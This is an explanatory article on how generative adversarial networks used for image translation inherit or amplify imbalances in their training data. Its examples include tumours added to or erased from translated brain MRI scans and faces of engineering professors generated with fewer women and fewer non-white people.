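# Whether generative adversarial networks reproduce the biases of their training data in image translation and inference

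## How image-translating GANs work and what bias means here

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns to produce new images resembling those in a training set. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method. The first GANs made images from random noise. Within a few years, researchers were also using them for image translation. Image translation turns an image from one set (the source domain) into the corresponding image in another (the target domain), such as a sketch into a photograph, a summer landscape into a winter one, or one type of brain scan into another.

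Training sets are rarely balanced. A collection of face photographs may contain few people with dark skin, and a hospital archive may hold far more sick patients than healthy ones. Whether a GAN reproduces this imbalance in its translations matters most when someone treats the output as fact about the person pictured, as a doctor would with a translated scan. Most of the experiments on GANs date from 2018 to 2023. Newer work examines much the same question in diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps.

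### The generator and the discriminator

One of the two networks, the generator $G$, takes a list of random numbers $z$ and outputs an image. The other, the discriminator $D$, takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1: an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training set and not from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on a single quantity:

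$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\log\big(1 - D(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is an average over images $x$ from the training set, and the second is an average over the generator's images, $x = G(z)$. The first is high when real images score near 1, and the second is high when generated images score near 0. Adjusting $D$ to raise the sum therefore makes it a better detector, and adjusting $G$ to lower the sum makes the generated images harder to detect. Training alternates between the two. (In practice the generator's step usually maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead. Early on, when the fakes are obvious, the original term gives the generator almost nothing to learn from.)

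This formula does not compare a generated image with a correct one. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ describe how common an image is among real and generated images. Suppose 20% of the training faces have glasses, only 10% of the generated faces do, and the two sets are otherwise the same. The best discriminator scores a face with glasses at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 0.67, and a face without them at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 0.47. Glasses are then evidence that an image is real, so the generator can lower its loss by drawing them more often, whether or not a particular face should have them, until the share reaches 20% and both scores are 0.5.

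Goodfellow and colleagues proved more generally that, with the best discriminator, the generator's loss equals $-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g)$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart the data distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ and the generator's distribution $p_g$ are, and it is zero only when they are identical. A perfectly trained GAN would therefore copy the proportions of its training set exactly, including any imbalances.

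The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Real networks meet neither condition, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for global convergence fail for them. A common result is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of image in its training set. Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) argue in *Imperfect ImaGANation* that mode collapse affects rare kinds most, because the discriminator is seldom shown them and so gives the generator little feedback on how to produce them. In theory, an ideal GAN copies the proportions of its training data, but mode collapse would exaggerate the imbalances in that data, so one has to measure which happens in a given GAN.

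### Four ways to translate an image

An image-translating GAN starts from an input image instead of pure noise. Lu, Öfverstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Is image-to-image translation the panacea for multimodal image registration?*, describe the task as moving an image from a source domain to a target domain without losing the content that matters. The adversarial loss pushes the output to match the target domain. Preserving the content requires something more, and designs differ mainly in what they add to do this.

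**pix2pix.** Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, used paired training: for every input $x$ the training set also holds the true output $y$. Their discriminator receives the input alongside the output and scores the two together, and a second term penalises pixel differences from the true image:

$$G^* = \arg\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{cGAN}(G, D) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\,\|y - G(x, z)\|_1$$

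Either addition ties the output to the input. When Isola and colleagues removed both, the generator collapsed and produced nearly the same street scene for every input. A recognition network run on the generated scenes had a per-pixel accuracy of 0.22, compared with 0.57 when the discriminator was given the input again. With the pixel term restored, giving the discriminator the input made little difference (0.66 with it, 0.64 without).

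**CycleGAN.** Pairs are often impossible to get. No photograph exists of what Monet had in front of him, and no hospital has an X-ray of the same patient sick and healthy at the same moment. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, worked from two unpaired collections, $X$ and $Y$. CycleGAN trains a generator $G$ from $X$ to $Y$ and another, $F$, from $Y$ back to $X$, each with its own discriminator, and adds a cycle-consistency loss that penalises any difference between an image and its round trip:

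$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{GAN}(G, D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{GAN}(F, D_X) + \lambda \big( \mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1 \big)$$

The adversarial losses alone are not enough, because a large enough network could map the inputs to any random permutation of the target images and still match the target set. The cycle loss rules out many of these mappings but not all. Zhu and colleagues found that their system often turned Monet's daytime paintings into photographs of sunsets, a mapping that satisfies both losses equally well. They fixed this by adding a loss that discourages a generator from altering images already in its target domain. The horse-to-zebra translator also failed on a picture of a man on horseback, because its training images contained no riders. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and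 Honari (2018) concluded that a medical image translator trained to match a target set can add or remove a tumour.

**StarGAN.** With CycleGAN's approach, translating among $k$ domains takes $k(k-1)$ generators. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, needed only one, which takes the image together with a label for the desired domain, such as blond hair or old age. The discriminator gains a second output, a domain classifier, and the generator minimises

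$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathcal{L}_{cls} + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}$$

where the three terms penalise an output that looks fake, an output that the domain classifier puts in the wrong domain, and a failure to recover the original image when the generator runs again with the old label. The domain classifier knows a domain only through its labelled examples, so anything that regularly accompanies a label may help to satisfy it. In CelebA, a much-used set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, blond men make up less than 1% of the training images, according to *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025). An edit that makes a man's face more feminine could plausibly help it pass as blond.

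**An encoder in front of StyleGAN.** StyleGAN is a GAN that draws an image from a stack of "style vectors", some governing coarse structure and others fine detail. Richardson, Alaluf and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding in Style*, took a StyleGAN that was already trained, froze it, and put an encoder $E$ in front: a network that takes an image and outputs 18 style vectors of 512 numbers each. Their system, pSp, computes

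$$\text{pSp}(x) = G(E(x) + \bar{w})$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the generator's average style vector. Training involves no discriminator. The losses compare the output with the desired image, pixel by pixel and by perceptual similarity, and for faces a recognition network also checks identity. One more term pulls the codes towards the average, which improved image quality, especially on ambiguous tasks. A dataset's habits can still get in, by a different route. The encoder can only select from what the frozen generator is able to draw, and where the input leaves a detail open, the pull is towards the average of the generator's own training set.

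### Two meanings of "inference"

Engineers use "inference" for running a trained model on a new image, as opposed to training it. Isola and colleagues write of "inference time" in this sense. Statisticians use the word for working out something unobserved from something observed, and a plain GAN has no means of doing that. It goes from code to image with no way back, a gap that Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, call a "lack of inference capability". To edit a real photograph $x$ with a GAN, one must first find a code that reproduces it:

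$$z^* = \arg\min_z \ell(G(z), x)$$

where $\ell$ measures the distance between two images. A direct search for $z^*$ reconstructs the photograph well but slowly. An encoder, which is an inference network in this statistical sense, is fast and loses more. In Richardson and colleagues' comparison a search took 182 seconds per image and pSp took 0.1, while the score for facial similarity to the original was 0.77 for the search and 0.56 for pSp.

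A model can also infer a whole unobserved image, such as the sharp version of a blurred face or a scan the patient never had. Several images may fit the same input, and which one the model produces depends on its training data. This is fairly harmless when the missing detail is the texture of hair, but less so when it is whether the person was wearing glasses.

### Three things called bias

The simplest kind of bias is unequal composition. A dataset's composition is the share of its images that have some attribute. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) define the bias of an attribute as that share minus the share in an ideal reference distribution, in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. Choosing the reference takes judgement. For tumours, it might be the rate among a hospital's patients, and for faces, the make-up of a country's population or the world's.

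*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls any correlation between what a model should predict and a feature irrelevant to the intended task spurious. Its running example is a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the photographs have water behind them, so the background helps predict the type of bird without defining it. This correlation exists in the world, but others come from data collection, as when every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. Such a feature becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of the intended features. Spurious correlations can occur even when each feature is evenly split across the dataset. For example, in a dataset of 50 men and 50 women where half the people wear glasses, all the people wearing glasses could be men.

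Bias can also appear as unequal image quality. A GAN may generate the right number of faces from a minority group but draw them badly, and counting attributes won't reveal this. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) therefore measured the perceived quality of faces as well as racial proportions in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*.

### Inheritance and amplification

A GAN inherits an imbalance in its training data if its output has the same proportions, and amplifies it if the output is skewed further in the same direction. When Jain and colleagues trained DCGAN, an early and widely used GAN, on photographs of engineering professors, the share of faces with feminine features fell from 20% in the training set to 6.67% in the generated images.

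The term "bias amplification" goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), which studied models that exaggerated the gender bias of their training data. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that the idea is attractive because it uses the training data as the baseline, so nobody has to agree first on what a fair proportion would be. However, a model that faithfully reproduces a badly skewed dataset gets a perfect score.

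Zhang and colleagues measure the change as $|P_{\text{gen}}(C) - P_{\text{data}}(C)|$, the difference between an attribute's share in the outputs and its share in the data. This is 13 percentage points in the example above, but it would be the same for a rise from 20% to 33%, so researchers also need to state the direction. They usually count attributes in thousands of generated images with an attribute classifier, a separate network trained to recognise the attribute. For spurious correlations in diffusion models, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) compares the share of images that fit the correlation (male surgeons, female nurses) in the dataset with the share in the outputs. One family of models can show both inheritance and amplification. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, a small model nearly matched CelebA's 58% women and 42% men, while deeper models trained on the same images exaggerated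 the gap.

Translation adds another baseline, the input images. Suppose 50 of 100 test scans show tumours, but only 20% of the images in the translator's target set did. A faithful translator would return 50 scans with tumours, whatever it trained on. One that returned 20 would have inherited the target set's composition, and one that returned 7 would have amplified its imbalance. Inheritance can look like success in a GAN that starts from noise, because no single output has a right answer, but in translation each of the 30 tumours lost through inheritance is a mistake about a particular patient.

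### Counterfactual explanations

Image translators are also used to explain other models. A counterfactual explanation is a version of an input changed as little as possible to make a classifier give a different answer. For a pneumonia classifier, it could be the patient's own chest X-ray with just enough cloudiness removed from the lungs to change the answer to "healthy". A saliency map, the more common alternative, highlights the regions that contributed to the answer. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) argue in *GANterfactual* that such a map doesn't show what about those regions mattered, which is a serious gap when the sign of disease is a texture.

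GANs are well suited to making counterfactual images because the task closely resembles image translation. A counterfactual has to stay close to the original image while crossing into another class, and a translator has to keep an image's content while moving it into another domain. The adversarial loss also pushes the output towards realistic X-rays, whereas methods that paste in patches from other images often produce unrealistic ones. Unpaired training helps too, since classifier datasets rarely contain paired images. But an ordinary CycleGAN trained on sick and healthy X-rays does not explain a classifier, because the classifier had no part in its training. It shows how the two sets of images differ, and the classifier may use only some of those differences or misclassify some images. Mertes and colleagues therefore added the classifier's decision to the loss. The edited image then depends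 on both trained models, so a change in it may reflect the GAN's training data as easily as anything the classifier relies on.

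## Brain scans: tumours added and removed by translation

An MRI scanner can produce several kinds of image of the same brain. T1-weighted scans show anatomy clearly, and T2-weighted scans highlight fluid. FLAIR scans look like T2 scans with the ordinary fluid around the brain darkened, so that tumours and swelling stand out. Each extra kind of scan takes more time in the scanner, so researchers would like to compute one kind from another. Cohen and colleagues translated FLAIR scans into T1 scans and varied the share of tumours in the training data. A CycleGAN whose T1 training scans were all healthy removed tumours from patients' images. When all its T1 training scans had tumours, it added tumours to images of healthy brains.

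### The experiment

The scans came from the synthetic part of BRATS2013, a public brain tumour dataset. It includes both scan types for each simulated brain, so Cohen and colleagues could compare every translation with the correct scan. They started with 1,700 slices (flat cross-sections of a brain), half of them with a tumour. They built their training sets from 1,400 of these and tested on the other 300, of which 53% had a tumour.

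They trained three types of translator:

- a CycleGAN;
- a conditional GAN, whose discriminator sees the FLAIR scan together with the T1 scan, as in pix2pix;
- a network with no discriminator, trained only on pix2pix's pixel term, known as the L1 loss.

For each type they tried 11 tumour shares from 0% to 100%, which makes 33 models.

CycleGAN trains on unpaired images, so Cohen and colleagues could keep tumours in half of its FLAIR scans and vary only the share of T1 scans with tumours. The conditional GAN and the L1 network need paired scans, and a tumour in a FLAIR scan is also in its T1 partner, so the tumour share changed in both sets together. Only CycleGAN, therefore, ever trained on source and target sets with different tumour shares.

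To score the outputs, Cohen and colleagues used a small neural network instead of a doctor to label each translated scan as healthy or tumour. The network was right on 80% of the test set. They also computed the average pixel error against the true T1 scan. This error should rise sharply if a translator adds or removes something large.

### Where the target dataset enters each loss

Cohen and colleagues compared the losses in a table. Here it is in the notation used above for CycleGAN, where $x$ is a scan from the FLAIR set $X$ and $y$ a scan from the T1 set $Y$:

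| | Discriminator maximises | Translator minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim Y}[\log D(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}[\log(1 - D(G(x)))]$ | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}[-\log D(G(x))]$ |
| CycleGAN | the same as for the plain GAN | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}[-\log D(G(x)) + \lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1]$ |
| Conditional GAN | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\log D(y, x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D(G(x), x))]$ | $\mathbb{E}_{x}[-\log D(G(x), x)]$ |
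| L1 | (no discriminator) | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\lVert G(x) - y \rVert_1$ |

In the plain GAN, the target scans $y$ appear only in the first term of the discriminator's loss, so the translator learns about T1 scans only through the discriminator. When tumours are rarer in the translator's outputs than in the T1 set, the discriminator treats a tumour as evidence that a scan is real, regardless of the patient, as it did with glasses in the earlier example.

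CycleGAN keeps that discriminator and adds a cycle term. This term compares the original FLAIR scan with its reconstruction, so it can't measure whether the T1 scan in between was correct. The full CycleGAN also runs the loop the other way, translating real T1 scans to FLAIR and back. But if none of those T1 scans has a tumour, that loop doesn't reward $G$ for drawing one.

The conditional GAN's discriminator is trained on real pairs of FLAIR and T1 scans. Changing the tumour share changes how often each kind of pair appears, but not which T1 scan belongs with a given FLAIR scan. In principle, then, the tumour share shouldn't affect the translation, provided that both kinds of pair appear and the FLAIR scan shows clearly whether there is a tumour. Cohen and colleagues object that, in practice, a discriminator has limited capacity and may use more of it on features that are common in the training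 set than on rare ones. Their table also lists no pixel term for this model, so it is pix2pix without the part that ties each output directly to the true scan.

The L1 loss compares each output, pixel by pixel, with the target scan for the same input. It has no term that compares the outputs as a group with the T1 set. The training data still matter, because the network can only learn to translate the kinds of input it has seen.

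### How many scans have to change

The damage from matching the wrong target set has a minimum size, and it takes only a little arithmetic to find it. Suppose a share $p$ of the inputs have tumours and the outputs must have a share $q$. Let $\alpha$ be the share of all scans that go in healthy and come out with a tumour, and $\beta$ the share that go in with a tumour and come out healthy. Then

$$q = p + \alpha - \beta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha + \beta \;\geq\; |\alpha - \beta| = |p - q|.$$

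Translation changes the class of at least $|p - q|$ of the scans. If half the scans show tumours before translation and 80% show them afterwards ($p = 0.5$, $q = 0.8$), at least 30% of all scans change class. The fewest scans change when all the changes are to healthy scans, and even then 60% of the healthy scans gain a tumour. With $q = 0.2$, as in the earlier example of 100 scans, tumours disappear instead. When $q$ is 0 or 1, one class disappears entirely.

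A translator processes each scan separately, so its output doesn't depend on the other scans in the test set. If it has learned to add tumours to 60% of healthy scans, and it treats new scans as it treated the training scans, then a clinic that sends it only healthy scans will get 60% of them back with tumours.

This lower bound assumes a translator that matches the target share exactly, which real translators only approximate. A translator can still add or remove tumours when the shares are equal. With $p = q = 0.5$ the bound is zero, but a translator that added a tumour to every healthy scan and removed the tumours from every other scan would match the target set as well as one that changed no diagnoses.

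The same reasoning extends to any number of classes, where the minimum becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2020) described the general problem, which they call semantics flipping, in *Semantically Robust Unpaired Image Translation for Data with Unmatched Semantics Statistics*. One of their examples is translation from street scenes in the video game GTA to Cityscapes, a set of real street photographs. The game images contain more sky and the photographs more vegetation, so unpaired translators tend to turn patches of sky into trees. They argue that nearly all unpaired datasets have such mismatches unless they are built very carefully. The standard horse-to-zebra set, for example, has more zebras than horses.

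Jia and colleagues' remedy adds small random disturbances to the network's internal features for an input, and penalises the translator if the content of the output changes. A translator that turns some patches of sky into trees but leaves near-identical patches alone must be relying on tiny differences between them, and the penalty discourages that. The method reduced flipping compared with CycleGAN and three other methods, though it was not designed around medical scans. It would presumably help most at intermediate values of $q$. At $q = 0.8$ the translator has to use something irrelevant to separate the 60% of healthy scans that get a tumour from the 40% that don't. At $q = 1$ every healthy scan gets a tumour, so there is little inconsistency to penalise.

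### Why the round trip does not prevent it

If CycleGAN erases a tumour when translating a FLAIR scan to T1, the return network $F$ should fail to rebuild the tumour in the FLAIR scan, and the cycle loss should be high.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, showed how CycleGAN gets around this. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 street maps. One photograph contained a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map correctly showed that area as solid grey, but the return network still put every dot back in the right place. Turning up the contrast in the seemingly blank parts of the map revealed a faint, fine-grained pattern that real maps don't have.

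They then tested how fragile the pattern was. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction, but noise that varied slowly across the image did little harm. The information about the photograph was therefore mostly in the faint pattern, not in the roads and buildings that a person would read off the map. They could also make the return network produce any aerial photograph they chose by adding a faint signal to virtually any map.

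CycleGAN hides information in the map because many different photographs fit the same map (roofs vary in colour, trees in position), and the return network could not recover the right photograph from the visible map alone. The same problem arises with brain scans when the share of scans with tumours differs between the two training sets. If the T1 scans must all look healthy, that includes those made from FLAIR scans with tumours, and a faint pattern can carry the information about the tumour to the return network. A pattern can also mark invented tumours, since the return network needs some way to distinguish the tumours it should remove from the ones it should keep.

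Cohen and colleagues cite this finding as the reason the cycle loss gives no guarantee. They did not look for a hidden pattern in their own scans, so this mechanism is likely but not demonstrated for the tumours. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the network an extra image channel to store the leftover information. That would make the hiding unnecessary, but the visible scan could still be wrong.

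### What each loss did

CycleGAN changed the most. The larger the share of tumour scans in its T1 training set, the higher the percentage of its outputs that the classifier labelled as tumours, although the test scans were the same every time. The arithmetic predicts this shift, and it occurred despite the cycle loss, which should limit it.

The conditional GAN's labels were steadier, but its pixel error changed with the share of training scans that contained tumours. Labels alone also miss changes in how a tumour looks. In both adversarial models, the tumour in a given patient's scan was faint when that share was low and grew as it rose. This happened even in patients Cohen and colleagues picked out because the classifier detected their tumours in all 33 translations. A doctor measuring a tumour to see whether treatment was working would get a measurement that depended partly on the training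 set.

The L1 network was the steadiest of the three. Its one clear failure was that it could not translate scans with tumours after training only on scans without them. When trained only on tumour scans, it still translated healthy brains well. Cohen and colleagues put this down to the healthy tissue that surrounds the tumour in every slice.

The adversarial loss is probably to blame for CycleGAN's steady drift, since the discriminator rewards matching the target set. But the L1 network had no discriminator and still lost tumours when its training set had none. Any learned translator can fail on a disease it has never seen, with or without a discriminator. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial loss, because CycleGAN differed from the L1 network in having a discriminator, training without pairs, and being the only one with a mismatch between source and target.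 The conditional GAN also had a discriminator but trained on pairs, and its labels were much more stable than CycleGAN's. So a good part of CycleGAN's errors seems to come from unpaired training on mismatched sets, where an L1 loss can't be used.

The experiment has other limits. The scans are simulated, and the most striking images come from training sets with no tumours or only tumours; Cohen and colleagues call the demonstration a "caricature". They trained one model for each combination of loss and tumour share, so the experiment doesn't show how much two runs with the same data would differ. The classifier is wrong on one scan in five, so it will report tumours in some faultless translations, although its known error rates allow a correction. These limits don't explain the trend across the 11 training sets. Fixed classifier error rates would flatten such a trend rather than create it,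 and a chance result in one run would not fit the results from training sets with similar tumour shares.

They advised that doctors should not interpret such images directly, but they did not object to using them as extra training data for other models.

### Lesions lost and invented in later work

Researchers do train image translators on data with no disease in it, since public collections of scans from healthy volunteers are convenient. *Data Synthesis and Adversarial Networks* (Osuala, Kushibar and colleagues, 2022), a review of 164 publications on GANs in cancer imaging, lists the imbalance between healthy and sick subjects among the field's particular difficulties.

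In *What can we learn about a generated image corrupting its latent representation?*, Tomczak, Gupta and colleagues (2022) studied translation between CT and MRI scans of the abdomen. They trained their main model, an unpaired GAN with an extra loss to preserve the shape of the liver, on healthy scans, then gave it CT scans of patients with liver tumours. Small tumours vanished in translation to T1 MRI, though large ones survived, and all the tumours shown survived translation to T2. When the researchers blacked out a square of the input, the model filled it with plausible healthy tissue.

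The $|p - q|$ argument does not explain these losses, because the source and target scans were all healthy, so both shares were zero. The losses look more like the L1 network's failure on an unfamiliar disease, though milder, since the large tumours remained after translation.

Tomczak and colleagues tested a way to flag possible errors in translated scans. They added noise to the network's internal code for a scan, generated ten versions, and marked the places where the versions disagreed. The marks appeared where small tumours had gone missing and over the blacked-out squares. This is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of example images, and the confidence score tracked the quality of a later liver-outlining step only when the translations were already fairly good.

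Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), writing from the US Food and Drug Administration, similarly say in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that hallucinations "must be expected" when a translation model is given a scan of a disease that was absent from its training data. They define a hallucination as an error plausible enough to pass for the truth, and give tumours added in FLAIR-to-T1 translation as an example. They argue that no later processing can recover what the source scan did not record, so the model fills the gap with patterns learned from other patients. For this reason they advise against generating a CT scan, which shows anatomy, from a PET scan, which shows the uptake of a radioactive tracer. They add that finding all the errors may take a real reference scan, but a clinic that skipped the real scan to save time won't have one.

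In *DREAM*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) collected examples of false findings in nuclear medicine. One PET scan generated from an MRI shows too much glucose uptake in a region that doctors check for Alzheimer's disease. The paper names over-represented patterns in the training data as one cause. If lesions in the training scans are often in the liver, a model may add liver lesions to scans of patients who have none. The paper classes a missing lesion as an ordinary error, and its definition of hallucination covers only added features. It would therefore include the tumours added in Cohen and colleagues' experiment but not the ones removed.

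Erased lesions are a problem in practice, and standard scores can miss them. According to *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, a 2024 review, the organisers of the second round of *fastMRI*, a public competition to rebuild MRI scans from incomplete measurements, found that many of the best entries produced false features and some made abnormal structures look normal. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images are, did not detect these errors.

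Newer models than GANs also have this problem. In *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation*, Gkotsis, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a brain scan would look like after an injection of contrast agent, a dye that makes active tumour tissue light up. They used data from 335 patients and tested a diffusion model, another type of network called a conditional neural field, and a hybrid of the two. All three models almost entirely missed a small lesion at the back of one patient's brain, and all three missed a small bright region beside another patient's old surgical site. That region was the most important finding in the scan and a possible sign that the tumour was coming back. The diffusion model also drew a bright ring, typical of aggressive tumours, around a low-grade tumour.

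That last error is consistent with the imbalance in the training data, in which 259 of the 335 patients (77%) had high-grade tumours. But it occurred in only one patient, and Gkotsis and colleagues did not vary that proportion, so the imbalance is only a possible cause.

A method can score well on average and still make such misses. The researchers trained networks to outline tumours and measured the overlap with experts' outlines by the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1. For the whole tumour, the score was 0.878 with the real contrast scan and 0.875 without any contrast scan, so even a useless synthetic scan would have scored well on this measure. For the part of the tumour that lights up, the score was 0.745 with the real scan, 0.434 without one, 0.487 with the diffusion model's version and 0.739 with the version from the hybrid, which still missed the possible recurrence.

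### Paired, unpaired and diffusion methods compared

Studies disagree on whether newer methods translate scans better than GANs. *Comparative Analysis of GAN and Diffusion for MRI-to-CT translation* (2025) cites earlier work by Lyu and Wang in which a GAN tended to introduce severe artefacts and diffusion models did not. Since then, two studies have directly compared methods for T1-to-T2 translation in the brain, and one ranked diffusion first while the other ranked it last.

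Moschetto, Puglisi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GANs, Diffusion Models, and Flow Matching for T1w-to-T2w MRI Translation*, built every method around the same kind of network and trained it on paired scans of healthy adults. Flow matching learns a smooth path from a starting image or noise to the target image. Kiani Kalejahi, Danishvar and Rajabi (2026), in *GAN-Based Cross-Modality Brain MRI Synthesis*, used scans of brain tumour patients and compared CycleGANs trained on paired and unpaired scans with a diffusion model and a GAN containing a transformer. They also took a network trained to outline tumours on real T2 scans and ran it on the synthetic ones.

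| Method | SSIM, Moschetto and colleagues | SSIM, Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues | Whole-tumour Dice, Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real T2 scan | – | – | 0.86 |
| pix2pix (paired) | 0.862 | – | – |
| CycleGAN, paired | – | 0.90–0.92 | 0.83 |
| CycleGAN, unpaired | – | 0.82–0.85 | 0.78 |
| GAN with transformer | – | 0.86–0.89 | – |
| Flow matching | 0.715–0.732 | – | – |
| Diffusion | 0.363–0.469 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.85 |

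The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement about diffusion. Moschetto and colleagues took one slice from each of 2,195 people and trained on 80% of them, or about 1,750 slices. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues had around 24,000 after augmentation (adding flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies). Moschetto and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for larger datasets. GANs are still much faster. In Moschetto and colleagues' study, pix2pix took 0.05 seconds per slice and the diffusion models took 41 to 58. In Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues' study, the times were under 0.05 seconds for GANs and 2 to 3 seconds for diffusion.

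In one PET example from Xia and colleagues, a diffusion model produced a clearer image than a conventional network but also added more false detail, so sharpness does not show which method is safer.

There is less evidence for the lesion results than for the averages. Moschetto and colleagues looked at two test subjects with white matter lesions, small damaged patches that also occur in people considered healthy. Pix2pix preserved the lesions, flow matching sometimes removed them, and both diffusion models failed to reproduce them accurately. In contrast, Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues found that diffusion best preserved the edges and interiors of tumours, while the unpaired CycleGAN sometimes weakened small bright spots. Their case for pairing is weaker than it appears from the table. The training procedure they give for the paired CycleGAN has no term that compares an output with its true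 partner, and they state that the losses are the same as in unpaired training, so it is unclear how the pairs produced the improvement.

Neither study repeats Cohen and colleagues' test. Moschetto and colleagues used only paired images, which rules out a mismatch between source and target. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues drew their unpaired T1 and T2 slices from the same pool of tumour patients, so the two sets had a similar composition. Their unpaired CycleGAN blurred small lesions even without training data that pushed it to change the number of tumours. Data from a hospital that took its T1 scans from patients and its T2 scans from healthy volunteers would add that pressure, and these comparisons do not show how a diffusion model would perform under it.

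## Celebrity faces translated into engineering professors

Jain and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to turn celebrities into engineering professors, and in the examples they show, it also lightened dark skin and made women look more like men. The target set consisted of faculty photographs, mostly of white men. A similar mismatch led CycleGAN to erase tumours in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, where the target set had none. Cohen and colleagues could compare the output with the true scan, but there is no true image of a given actress as a professor.

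Jain and colleagues published the study as a preprint in 2020 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2022. Its most reliable numbers come from a related experiment in which GANs generated images of professors from random noise.

### Professors generated from noise

The researchers downloaded faculty photographs from the websites of 47 highly ranked US engineering schools. They cropped each photograph to the face so that a GAN could not fool the discriminator just by copying plain studio backgrounds. The resulting dataset had 17,245 headshots, each shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

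They trained three kinds of GAN on these. DCGAN uses the original GAN loss. The other two are designed to make the output more varied. AdaGAN trains a series of generators, each concentrating on images that the earlier ones cover poorly, and ProGAN gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch differ.

About 30 paid online workers then labelled each face in a sample as mostly masculine, mostly feminine or neither, and its skin as white, non-white or "can't tell". Jain and colleagues used the majority label, but call these labels a crude measure because nobody can establish a person's gender or race from a photograph. They left AdaGAN out of the human study because its faces were of such poor quality. They also ran Microsoft's Azure face software, which labels gender, on 5,000 of the faculty photographs and 5,000 images from each type of GAN.

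| Images | Feminine, by majority of workers | Non-white, by majority of workers | Female, by Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty photographs | 20% | 24% | 16.5% |
| DCGAN | 6.67% | 1.33% | 11.8% |
| ProGAN | 18% | 11.33% | 14.8% |
| AdaGAN | – | – | 3.9% |

DCGAN amplified both imbalances. Jain and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0032 for the fall in feminine faces, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about three times in a thousand if DCGAN reproduced the proportions in its training data. ProGAN nearly preserved the share of feminine faces but halved the share of non-white ones.

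The workers' percentages are based on only 50 real faces and 150 from each GAN, 50 from each of three training runs. Ten of the real faces looked feminine, compared with 10 of DCGAN's. Twelve of the real faces looked non-white, compared with 2 of DCGAN's and 17 of ProGAN's. Jain and colleagues give a p-value of 0.00105 for the difference in non-white faces between the real images and ProGAN's, but the same test on these counts gives about 0.014, which is weaker evidence though still suggestive. The 50 real faces also give only a rough estimate for the whole dataset, since 10 feminine faces out of 50 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 11% to 33%.

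*Imagining an Engineer* (Jain, Manikonda and colleagues, 2018) had already reported the same pattern in a pilot on a different set of researchers' photographs. The pilot compared 60 real faces with 60 generated by a DCGAN. The share of faces labelled feminine fell from 16.67% to 5.08%, and the share labelled non-white fell from 30.91% to 13.56%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the workers was 0.765 for gender but only 0.326 for skin colour, so the labels behind the racial figures are much less reliable.

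In Azure's labels, the share of women fell by less than a third for DCGAN, compared with two thirds in the workers' labels. DCGAN's faces are blurry, and people may guess "masculine" or "white" when they can't tell. Jain and colleagues thought this unlikely, because no more than four workers ever chose "neither" or "can't tell" for the same image. But workers who guess "masculine" by default wouldn't choose those options, so the low count doesn't rule out guessing. Azure may also misclassify blurry faces. For gender, the direction of the change is fairly secure because both sets of labels show it, but its size is uncertain.

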